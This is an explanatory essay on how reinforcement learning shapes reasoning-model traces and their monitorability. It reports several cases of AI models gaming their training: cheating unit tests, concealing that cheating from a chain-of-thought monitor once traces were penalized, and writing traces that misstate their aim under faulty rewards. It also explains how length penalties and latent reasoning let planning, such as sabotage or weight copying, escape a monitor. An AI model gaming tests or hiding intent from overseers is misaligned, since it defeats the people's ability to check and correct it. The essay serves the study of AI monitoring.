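Hint tests and edits are hard to apply to an agent at work because they require running the model again under slightly different conditions. A monitor deciding whether to block an action has only one run to examine and perhaps a few seconds to examine it. It can compare the trace with what the agent has done so far, but it usually can't test whether the stated reason was the real one.

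## What happens when training acts on the trace

Developers of reasoning models mostly try to score only the final answer, but training still changes the trace because the same weights produce both.

### How a reward for the answer reaches the trace

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, write the standard rule for this kind of training in a form that separates the trace from the answer. For a question *x*, a trace *z* and an answer *y*, the algorithm moves the weights in the direction

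E[ *R*(*y*) × ( ∇ log π(*z* | *x*) + ∇ log π(*y* | *x*, *z*) ) ]

The reward *R*(*y*) depends only on the answer *y*. It is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. π(*z* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes trace *z* in response to question *x*, and π(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that it then gives answer *y*. ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that most quickly increases the quantity after it, and E means an average over many attempts.

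The reward multiplies both terms in the brackets. The second term makes a rewarded answer more likely to follow the same trace. The first makes the trace itself more likely, although the trace plays no part in calculating *R*. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

log π(*z* | *x*) = log π(*z*₁ | *x*) + log π(*z*₂ | *x*, *z*₁) + …

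A single reward for a one-token answer therefore raises the probability of every token in a 1,000-token trace. In the apple problem, this includes both the step "23 − 20 = 3" and a stray "Hmm". Replacing *R* with DeepSeek's group-relative score *A* also lowers the probability of the tokens in traces that led to wrong answers.

Over many attempts, the wording that helps separates from the wording that was there by accident. Take a simplified case in which one adjustable number sets the odds that a trace contains some remark. The average push on that number is

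push = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

where *p* is the share of traces with the remark, *r*₁ is the average reward with it and *r*₀ the average reward without it. If 20% of traces contain the remark, and the model is right 60% of the time with it and 50% without, the push is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016, and the remark becomes more common. If it makes no difference to the reward, the push averages zero and only chance changes how often it appears. Whether the remark is true or readable doesn't enter into the formula.

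The answer term can also weaken the link between a trace and its answer. Zhou and colleagues imagine a trace that ends with 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. Some training methods push the model toward 6 regardless of the trace, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that this reinforces a mismatch between reasoning and answer. The standard rule reinforces the mismatch only when the model happens to write 6 after reasoning to 7. That attempt earns the full reward, so training makes both the bad reasoning and the contradictory answer more likely.

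### Penalizing bad thoughts

The most direct way to act on a trace is to grade its content. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes what happened when Bowen Baker and his colleagues tried this while training a model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini on programming tasks. In each task, the model was told to make a partly written code repository pass all the unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code works. The model alternated between reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing files.

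During training, the model learned to cheat the tests. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. Two of the model's tricks worked in nearly all the training environments, and each time the rate of cheating rose sharply until the team noticed and fixed the flaw.

The researchers used GPT-4o as the monitor. One version saw only the model's actions, and the other also saw its reasoning. The second caught far more of the cheating and missed very little of what the first caught. In the later exercise, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra missed more violations after reading the trace.

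A monitor this good could also serve as a training signal, and the researchers tried giving the model a lower reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. In symbols,

total reward = *R*(*y*) − λ × *M*(*z*)

where *M* is 1 if the monitor flags the trace and 0 if not, and λ is the size of the penalty. With a penalty of one point, four kinds of attempt would score as follows:

| Attempt | Reward for passing the tests | Penalty | Total |
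|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution that works | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest solution that fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheating that the trace reveals | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating that the trace does not reveal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty removes the benefit of cheating openly, but the model still earns the same total reward whether it solves the problem or cheats without revealing it in the trace.

In the experiment, the penalized model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than a model trained without the penalty. Much of the cheating continued, however, with few signs of it left in the trace, and the monitor missed almost all of it.

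An example with invented numbers shows why this is a bad trade for anyone who relies on the monitor. Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 100 attempts and the monitor catches 36. After training with the penalty, the model cheats in 25 of 100 attempts and the monitor catches 1. The model cheats less overall, but undetected cheating has risen from 4 attempts to 24.

The monitor in the penalty experiment read only the reasoning, because the researchers wanted to study supervision of the trace by itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the model could cheat this way only because the monitor did not also have access to its actions. A monitor with both would probably have been harder to evade. The experiment also covered only one kind of task, and the cheating often took little planning, so the model may have lost a habit of announcing its plans without becoming able to carry out hard ones silently.

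OpenAI advised developers against applying strong optimization pressure directly to traces. It was less definite about light pressure, which in its experiments could make models more capable and better behaved. But developers would have trouble knowing when to stop, because it is hard to measure when a model begins to hide its intent.

### Graded by accident

Developers who try to leave the trace alone can still reward or penalize it by accident. A large training run combines many environments built by different teams, each with a program or another model that scores the attempts. If any of these graders receives the whole transcript instead of just the answer, the trace can affect the reward.

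Anthropic has mistakenly exposed reasoning traces to the reward function more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's traces. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed traces while training Opus 4, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

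Redwood's account does not report a measured effect for any of these incidents. The percentages show how often the trace could have affected the grading, which may be much more often than it did.

Redwood argues that the larger error should have been easy to find by reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. With 8% of examples affected, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For an error that affects 0.01% of examples, the chance is about 1%. For errors this rare, Redwood suggests automatically changing the trace, leaving the rest of the attempt as it was, and checking whether the reward changes.

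The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces out of training. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had been given the traces too. It had built a system to detect the problem and had run it on past training. Redwood Research reports that the affected grader for GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.5% of the trajectories, which are complete attempts including any actions.

OpenAI looked for damage by comparing graders that could see the trace with graders that couldn't, and found no measurable difference in the rewards they gave. It also tracked its monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the much larger job for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

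This evidence makes a large effect unlikely. Redwood, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's report, agreed with its main conclusion but described a small effect that both checks could miss. If the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those cases, the penalty would apply to 15 attempts per million across the whole run. Redwood's own figure is ten times as high, which appears to be a mistake. Over time, the model might stop writing such things while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change.

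The comparison of graders isn't sensitive enough to rule this out. Redwood thinks two graders that can't see the trace might disagree 3% of the time because of slight differences in their instructions, so an effect on 1% of scores could go unnoticed. An effect that small could still matter in a run this large. If the run came to ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, 1% of 1.5% of it would be 1.5 billion tokens.

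OpenAI also ran experiments to see how much grading it takes to change a trace. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the properties OpenAI measured, including how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood found this evidence compelling for those properties but wanted similar tests for rarer ones, such as mentions of bad goals, which may change at a different rate.

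Redwood put the chance that the accident had suppressed signs of misalignment at roughly 3%. Even if it had, Redwood expected that the trace would probably still reveal an attempt by the model to do something harmful. The larger loss would be evidence about what the model is like. A developer would want that evidence before building the next model, especially if the next model is trained partly on this one's outputs.

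### When only the answer counts

Even if a developer avoids every such accident, the trace can still pick up the style of the answer, because the same weights produce both. If training rewards answers that sound confident and harmless, the model may start to reason in the same tone. Redwood calls this spillover and thinks it may well matter more than OpenAI's accident. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the trace than OpenAI's do. He attributes this mainly to spillover, since the models don't distinguish sharply between the trace and the answer, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer.

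That is an informed guess, but an experiment from October 2026 gives direct evidence that training on answers alone can produce misleading traces. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models from the same starting point. They rewarded one model in each pair for doing what the prompt asked and the other for doing something else, and never graded either model's trace.

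The study used three tasks. In the first, the prompt set a word limit, and the faulty reward favored answers that exceeded it. In the second, the model had to score two responses that people had liked equally, and the faulty reward favored the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the third, the prompt asked for a correct program, but the faulty reward favored programs that passed only some of the tests. A monitor then read the task and the trace, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated goal.

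| Task | Hacking after the correct reward | Hacking after the faulty reward | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Scoring responses | 0% | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Programming | 11% to 15% | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

The ranges cover three open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. For models trained on the faulty reward, the monitor flagged an average of only 18% of the attempts that involved hacking. The average monitorability score was 0.13, while guessing by coin flip would have scored at least 0.25.

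The word-limit task shows how this happens. The models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit, then wrote answers up to three times too long. These attempts earn the full reward, so the first term of the training rule reinforces the reasoning about the limit and the second reinforces the long answer. A trace that stated the real aim would earn no more reward. Nobody penalized these models for honesty, and the traces can mislead without any intention to deceive.

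We should be careful about applying this to frontier models. Writing too much or favoring one company's responses takes no reasoning, so the model never needed the trace to carry out the hack. Even defenders of monitoring expect it to be weak in such cases. A monitor that could also see the answer would catch overlong responses by counting words. The programming results varied so much between repeated runs that the average is not very informative. One model scored 0.27, with a spread of 0.27 on either side.

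Results from real training runs look better. In its December 2025 study, OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and found no material loss. The score rose in the early steps. OpenAI listed several ways such training might still reduce monitorability. For example, length limits could give models a reason to write less, and models could learn to avoid lines of reasoning that often end in a low reward. It also warned that two runs can't settle what would happen at a much larger scale.

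The two studies are compatible if most of OpenAI's rewards matched what its prompts asked for. In that case, reasoning about the prompt is also reasoning about how to earn the reward. Yan and Hewitt broke that connection completely, whereas a commercial training run probably breaks it only in some environments. Their result suggests that fixing faulty rewards protects the trace as well as the model's behavior. Part of the damage may also be reversible. Yan and Hewitt report training methods that restore much of the lost monitorability, as does *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026).

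### Language and gibberish

Some changes affect the wording of the trace more than its substance. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese. Training rewarded correct answers in any language, so switching languages partway through did not reduce the reward.

The language reward that DeepSeek used for its main model is a simple fraction:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

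A trace of 1,000 words with 100 in the wrong language scores 0.9. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward. If a right answer earns one point, correcting those 100 words would add a tenth as much reward as getting the answer right.

*DeepSeek-R1* compares training with and without the language reward on a smaller model with 7 billion weights. The traces stayed consistent in language with the reward, but mixed languages more and more as training went on without it. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores were slightly lower, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability.

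This reward acts directly on the trace, but it puts little pressure on the model to hide anything, because an admission of cheating scores as well as an innocent remark if both are in English. The safety reward that DeepSeek applied to the whole response is closer to what OpenAI warned about. DeepSeek trained the grader on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, and harmful content in the trace could lower the score even if the final answer was harmless. For helpfulness, DeepSeek graded only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. It applied the safety and helpfulness rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

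Training can also fill a trace with text that isn't in any language. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose used a grader to score how illegible DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The average score was 4.30, and 29.4% of traces scored above 7. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats the test using the same code but with a different company hosting the model. The average fell to 2.30, and no trace scored above 5.

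Both companies apparently stored the weights at the same reduced precision, so something else about how they ran the model must have caused the gap. Much of the gibberish in the original test may therefore have come from the hosting rather than training. Anyone who finds strange text in an open model's traces should try another provider before drawing conclusions about how the model thinks.

There is better evidence that training can cause the problem under some settings. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* trained small versions of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics while varying the temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens, and other settings. Several setups, especially those with a high temperature, produced models that were accurate but wrote nonsensical tokens in their traces. DeepSeek had encountered a similar problem and lowered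 the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in its last training stage because higher values led to incoherent text.

The training rule may explain this. At a high temperature, more odd tokens get into the traces by chance. If the model still reaches the right answer, the reward makes those tokens more likely along with the rest of the trace. The average effect on a harmless token is zero, but any one run has a limited number of attempts, so chance can change the wording a lot when no reward favors readable text. OpenAI lists this kind of random drift as a risk.

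Odd tokens that do nothing are a nuisance, because a reader can skip them. It would be more worrying if they carried information that the model uses and people can't read. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* offers a way to tell these cases apart by changing the trace and measuring how likely the model's original answer still is. If that probability is *p* with the original trace and *q* after the change, the basic score is

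(ln *p* − ln *q*) / −(ln *p* + ln *q*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, the score is about 0.91, and if the change makes no difference it is 0. (For rewording, the researchers reverse the sign.) They make three changes to each trace, and the combination of results points to the problem:

| What the trace is doing | Remove it | Reword it | Swap in unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reasoning | Answer much less likely | Little change | Much less likely |
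| Carrying information in its exact wording | Much less likely | Much less likely | Much less likely |
| Serving as filler for computation in the activations | Much less likely | Little change | Little change |
| Justifying an answer already chosen | Little change | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

The researchers trained 7-billion-weight models to show each fault. As training went on, the score meant to detect each fault moved away from its normal value, though at different speeds. The signal from rewording was strongest early and tended to fade, so a developer who tested only the finished model could miss it. These results don't show that ordinary training produces these faults. The researchers found it fairly hard to teach the second and third faults while keeping the answers accurate, which is mildly encouraging.

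### What models can't do on request

Another worry, separate from the effects of training, is that a model might alter its reasoning while it works, for example because it has read that someone is monitoring it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported on how well models can do this.

CoT-Control is a suite of more than 13,000 tasks that use problems from established tests in science, general knowledge, programming and the use of software tools. Each task adds an instruction about the trace, such as to reason entirely in lowercase, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. A model's score, called its CoT controllability, is the share of its traces that comply.

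The 13 reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They usually understood the instruction, and often wrote in the trace that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning raised the score only slightly. The researchers also searched automatically for prompts that would raise it further, but the improvement mostly disappeared on new kinds of instruction.

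Larger open models scored somewhat higher on controllability, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both lowered the score. In one open model with 7 billion weights, it fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. OpenAI says it doesn't yet understand why controllability is so low. The training rule is one plausible reason for the fall. If the reward depends only on the answer, a trace that follows an instruction about its own style gets no extra reward, and the ability to follow such instructions may weaken from lack of use.

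This is reassuring about one danger, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase when a user asks probably can't keep a complicated plan out of a long trace either. But OpenAI acknowledges that the test is indirect. It measures how well models follow users' instructions, and a model with its own reasons to hide something might behave differently. Some properties of a trace are also easier to control than others, and a few kinds of instruction can't cover them all.

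OpenAI began publishing controllability scores in its system cards with GPT-5.4 Thinking, so that a rise would be an early warning, and its flagship GPT-6 Astra has since scored higher. However, a low score is weak evidence about the effects of training. The penalty in OpenAI's 2025 experiment changed the weights that produced the model's trace, so the trace could change even if the model couldn't control it on request. Yan and Hewitt's models produced misleading traces even without such a penalty.

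## How written reasoning is absorbed into the model's weights

Training can change the wording of a trace, and it can also teach a model to solve problems without one. Suppose a developer's best model solves a large set of problems with long traces, and the developer trains the next model on the attempts that ended in right answers. If the training data include the full traces, the next model learns to write similar ones. If they include only shortened traces, or only questions and answers, the next model has to carry out in its activations some of the steps that the earlier model wrote down.

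The simplest method discards the written reasoning and trains the model only on the final answers. In 2024, this worked well for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model, on the task of joining the last letters of two words. The model was right 30% of the time when it answered immediately and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question in writing. Researchers had it rephrase and answer each practice question eight times, took the most common answer, and trained the model to give that answer directly. It was then right 98% of the time without writing anything first. The same method did poorly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, possibly because only about 57% of the answers used for training were correct.

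### Removing the working a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed the steps gradually instead, mostly using multiplication. Someone who works out 12 × 34 on paper writes 48 + 360 and then 408. Deng and colleagues put the digits of every number in reverse order, which makes them easier for a model to predict, so the trace is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer "8 0 4". They trained a model to write the whole trace, then deleted tokens from the start of the traces in the training data and kept training:

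| Tokens deleted | What the model learns to write after "2 1 × 4 3 =" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 6 | = 8 0 4 |

At each stage, training minimizes

−log P(*z*ₛ₊₁ … *z*ₘ, *y* | *x*)

where *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are the tokens of the full trace, and *s* is the number deleted so far. In the main experiments, *s* rose by 8 with every pass through the training data. A nine-digit multiplication takes 246 tokens to write out, so the trace was gone after about 31 passes.

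The model was GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million weights and was tiny even then.

| Digits in each number | Tokens in the full trace | Accuracy with the trace | Trained only on answers | Trace removed in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The models in the last two columns both answer directly and have the same number of layers. They differ only in whether their training included the written steps. On nine-digit problems, answering directly was about 11 times as fast as writing out the steps.

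The method has limits. With 11-digit numbers, accuracy fell to zero by the time the whole trace was gone, although a version that kept part of the trace stayed above 70% and ran four times as fast as the version with the full trace. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 68% with a trace, 38% when trained only on answers, and 51% after staged removal. Phi-3, a smaller model, scored 28% when trained only on answers and 31% after staged removal, so it had learned almost nothing from the traces that it could use without writing out its reasoning.

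Training was also fragile. When Deng and colleagues deleted 16 tokens per pass instead of 8, the model never learned seven-digit multiplication. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in random seed, one succeeded and one failed. Deleting from the end of the trace worked much worse than deleting from the start, perhaps because the last steps depend on the earlier ones and the model has only a few tokens left in which to compute them.

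### What the absorbed steps look like inside

Deng and colleagues acknowledged that their models lose the readable steps, and suggested looking for them in the activations. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) did this for a two-layer model that had learned four-digit multiplication through staged removal of the written steps.

They looked for one particular quantity, the running sum for each digit of the answer. To get digit *k*, counting from the right and starting at 0, you multiply every pair of digits whose positions add up to *k*, add the products, and add the carry from the previous digit. For 12 × 34:

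- Digit 0: 2 × 4 = 8. Write 8.
- Digit 1: 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
- Digit 2: 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. Write 4.

The model's first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results in the activations at different tokens. Its second layer collects the pairs needed for the next digit. Bai and colleagues estimated the running sum from a weighted sum of the activations. Their estimates were much more accurate for this model than for one that had trained only on answers and failed at the task.

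A reasoning step can therefore disappear from the text and still be readable by other means. But Bai and colleagues were studying a two-layer network and knew which number to look for. Nobody has a list of what to look for in a frontier model that is deciding how to handle a customer's data.

Bai and colleagues also trained a model to multiply without writing out any reasoning. Models trained on answers alone got about 1% of products right, even with 12 layers. A two-layer model reached 99% when it was also trained to predict the running sum from its activations. The earlier models therefore had enough layers, but ordinary training had failed to find the method. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the custom of writing digits in a line. With the digit products laid out on a grid, a network with just 321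 parameters can do long multiplication using only local steps.

Multiplication is well suited to absorption. Most of the 246 written tokens record products that don't depend on one another, so a network can compute them in parallel and then add them up. In theory, the addition needs only a fixed number of layers, however many products there are. Tracking the swapped cups probably has no such shortcut.

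### Rewards for brevity

Companies have a commercial reason to shorten traces, since every token costs money and keeps the user waiting. Arora and Zanette point out in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) that long traces can even force a company to serve its model at a loss. The technical report on Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model from the same period, describes a penalty on length.

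Arora and Zanette's version changes the reward to

reward = *C* × (1 − α × σ(*z*)), with *z* = (length − mean length) / standard deviation

*C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation come from the correct attempts at the same problem, so a long trace on a hard problem counts as long only if other correct attempts were shorter. σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Take α = 0.4, a mean of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 200:

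| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right, 800 tokens | 0.89 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.80 |
| Right, 1,200 tokens | 0.71 |
| Wrong, any length | 0 |

Training then makes the 800-token trace more likely relative to the 1,200-token one. The formula does not distinguish between a pointless repetition and a sentence that a monitor would have needed.

After only 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K with similar accuracy. The savings were smaller on harder problems. The model used 30% fewer tokens on MATH, with a loss of about 1% in accuracy, and 16% fewer on the AIME, with slightly better accuracy.

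Cruder length penalties do more damage. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a fixed penalty per token may teach a model to stop early and skip the problem. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty per step badly hurt results on the AIME, while a penalty aimed at particular steps shortened the average trace from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 at the same accuracy. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues that simple penalties fail partly because they don't match the difficulty of the problem.

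Newer designs apply the length penalty more carefully. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) finds that training is less likely to collapse when only correct answers are penalized for length. The method in *Shorten After You’re Right* (2026) also waits until accuracy is rising steadily before applying the penalty, and it cut traces on mathematics by 33% with no loss of accuracy. *LEASH* (2026) adjusts the penalty during training and reports 60% shorter traces with competitive results.

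There seems to be a limit to how far reasoning can be shortened without losing accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) compared several ways of controlling reasoning length and found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length in both mathematics and programming. They also warn that a length penalty may hinder a model from learning to reason.

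A length penalty can remove almost the whole reasoning trace if the task is easy enough. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights to judge whether a story has a plot hole. Adding a length penalty cut the average response from about 115 tokens to 17, which leaves room for little more than the verdict. Accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%.

### What the shorter trace leaves out

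Arora and Zanette's penalty mostly removed checking and second thoughts. According to the Paper Notes summary of their study, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, the average number of verification steps fell from 4.6 to 1.2, backtracking from 19.1 to 6.4, and attempts at another approach from 26.3 to 2.1. A monitor therefore sees fewer signs of doubt, which summaries also tend to leave out. The share of traces that passed a hint test fell from 62% to about 50%, compared with 30% for a model without reasoning training.

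*Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up of a short research project by Luc Feron and a colleague, reports the opposite result on the hint test. They used the same kind of penalty on Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-weight Nemotron model, and faithfulness rose as the traces got shorter. They also retested Arora and Zanette's models and found that faithfulness rose in those too.

Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a faithful trace. Arora and Zanette searched traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". Feron and his colleague asked a language model whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer. If a model writes that the professor favors D but that it should think for itself, and then answers D, the trace passes the first test but fails the second. Feron and his colleague largely reproduced the earlier numbers when they used the keyword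 method. Their results also changed a lot when they moved the hint within the prompt.

The second definition is closer to what faithfulness means, but a trace can fail it and still be useful to a monitor. If a trace mentions the professor and then denies the influence, the monitor can still see that the model noticed the hint. If brevity removes such mentions, the monitor loses that evidence even as the faithfulness score rises.

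Another study suggests this does happen. NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency* reports that researchers trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to produce reasoning traces of different lengths. The shorter traces mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, yet the hints changed the answers at nearly the same rate. Both studies include Qwen3-4B, so the choice of model can't explain the conflict. Differences in training or scoring might, and a fair test would apply both studies' scoring definitions to both sets of models.

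Feron and his colleague found one change that had nothing to do with hints. They asked Qwen3-4B to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained exactly one. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. The penalized model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had looked at whole paragraphs and found nothing wrong. Here the reasoning is shorter because the model did less checking. The trace accurately shows the careless check, and a monitor could notice it.

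A shorter trace can therefore mean that the model dropped repetition, did less work, or moved the work into its activations. We can't tell which from token counts alone. Guan and colleagues did find, though, that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (2026), which proposes a compression method, also concedes that shorter reasoning can be harder to audit when context or intermediate steps are missing.

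*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), found that compressing a model's reasoning traces often reduced its safety, its resistance to making things up, and its reliability in other languages. The pattern of losses differed between compression methods. They attribute the losses to compression changing the same weights that hold these properties. A version of training designed to protect the properties shortened traces by 19.3% with much smaller losses, so some of the damage is avoidable.

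### Measuring what a model can do without writing

To find out how much a model has absorbed, we can make it answer at once and compare the result with its score when it writes a trace. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) did this with three models. These are the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights:

| Test | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 23.1% | 91.1% |
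| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8% | 84.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4% | 45.7% |

All three models gained between 54 and 68 points from a trace on the two mathematics tests, and almost nothing on the exam and science questions. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found much the same pattern in prompted models, which benefited from traces mainly on mathematical, logical and algorithmic problems. The programming result varied by model, from a loss of 28.7 points to a gain of 23.2. It is also doubtful that programming answers count as answers without a trace, since a model can work things out step by step in the program it writes.

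Percentages like these are hard to compare over time, because a test that is difficult for one generation of models may be trivial for the next. A more lasting scale uses the time that people need. Researchers collect problems, estimate how long a skilled person takes on each, require the model to answer immediately, and fit a curve such as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *t* is the human solving time and β sets how steeply accuracy falls. When *t* equals *h*, the model is right half the time, so *h* is called its time horizon. A model with a horizon of one minute and a β of 1.2 would solve about 90% of ten-second problems and about 10% of six-minute problems.

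The time a person needs for a task is a rough measure of how many sequential steps it requires. Most people would need several minutes to multiply two nine-digit numbers, but Deng and colleagues' 12-layer model did it without writing out any intermediate steps. A network can compute in parallel the products that a person works out one at a time on paper. A time horizon measured on arithmetic may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model can plan or track a long sequence of changes.

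The measurement can also underestimate what a model can do without written reasoning. A reasoning model is trained to write before it answers, so it may do badly at immediate answers because it hasn't practiced them. Bai and colleagues' two-layer network went from about 1% to 99% accuracy with a different training method and no extra layers. To find out what a model could do silently, a developer would have to train it to answer directly before testing it.

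### Emptier traces, or harder problems

Some people infer from all this that traces will eventually be empty. The best objection starts from the limit on depth, which Sheffield and colleagues found has risen only slowly. If a model absorbs the easy steps, it can use its trace for longer problems. As a rough rule,

written steps needed ≈ *D* / *k*

where *D* is the longest chain of dependent steps in the problem and *k* is the number of those steps the model can do between one written step and the next. Suppose *D* is 60 and *k* is 3. The model has to write 20 steps. Its successor, with a *k* of 6, needs only 10, but people soon give it problems with a *D* of 120, and it is back to 20.

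This fits much of the evidence, including the falling token counts on FrontierMath. Arora and Zanette's penalty cut the text by half on easy problems but by only a sixth on the AIME. GPT-2 Small learned to do nine-digit multiplication without writing out its steps, but it still needed to write some of them for 11-digit multiplication.

Xin's tests with the boxes suggest, however, that better training could increase *k* a great deal before the model's depth limits it. Better pretraining also seems to increase *k*. Even if the trace stays the same length, a higher *k* makes it coarser. In the example above, each of the second model's 20 written steps covers six steps of reasoning instead of three, so a reader sees half as much of the argument.

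A dangerous plan also doesn't get harder as models improve. If an act of sabotage takes 12 dependent steps to plan, a model with a *k* of 3 has to write four of them down. A model with a *k* of 12 can keep the whole plan in its activations, and could do so while writing thousands of tokens on a mathematics research problem. Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard tasks force a model to think out loud would then still hold for the mathematics but no longer for the sabotage.

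*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that monitorability is consistently lower on harder tasks. It also finds that training that allows longer reasoning may limit gains in monitorability even when it improves performance.

Tests on successive models could show whether they are becoming less dependent on written reasoning. Suppose that a new model's time horizon with a trace rises from one hour to four, and its horizon without one rises from one minute to four. Silent ability has then grown no faster than written ability, and the horizon with a trace is still 60 times longer. If the silent horizon rises to 16 minutes instead, the ratio falls to 15, and absorption is catching up with the gains from written reasoning. A second check would be to remove the trace, or replace it with filler, on the hardest problems each model can solve.

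For safety, the most useful test would keep the tasks fixed. A developer could write problems that resemble the planning needed for sabotage or for copying a model's weights, and give them to every new model without letting it write out its reasoning. A steady rise in scores would be a warning, even if the models' reasoning traces on frontier problems were no shorter than before.

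## Reasoning in loops and vectors instead of words

A model that has learned to do much of its reasoning without writing it out still has a fixed number of layers, so it has to write out some of the steps in a long enough chain. Researchers have built models without this limit in two ways. One design feeds the model's own activations back in as its next input, in place of a word. The other runs the same layers several times before producing each word. Both allow long serial reasoning that never appears as text.

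### Feeding back a vector

An ordinary model uses the top layer's vector to pick a token, then feeds the vector stored for that token into the first layer. The Coconut method, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, leaves out the token:

ordinary model: *h* → token → stored vector for that token → next pass

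Coconut: *h* → next pass

Here *h* is the top layer's vector at the latest position. The model feeds vectors back this way for a set number of passes between two special markers, then returns to writing tokens. Hao and colleagues call each of these vectors a continuous thought.

They trained the model in stages, much as Deng and colleagues did when they deleted written steps. At stage *k*, they replaced the first *k* steps of each trace with *k* × *c* continuous thoughts, with *c* = 2 for mathematics. In the apple problem, the first stage would replace "23 − 20 = 3" with two vectors and train the model to continue with "3 + 6 = 9". The training loss covers only the remaining text, so the vectors have to help the model predict that text but don't have to encode the step they replaced.

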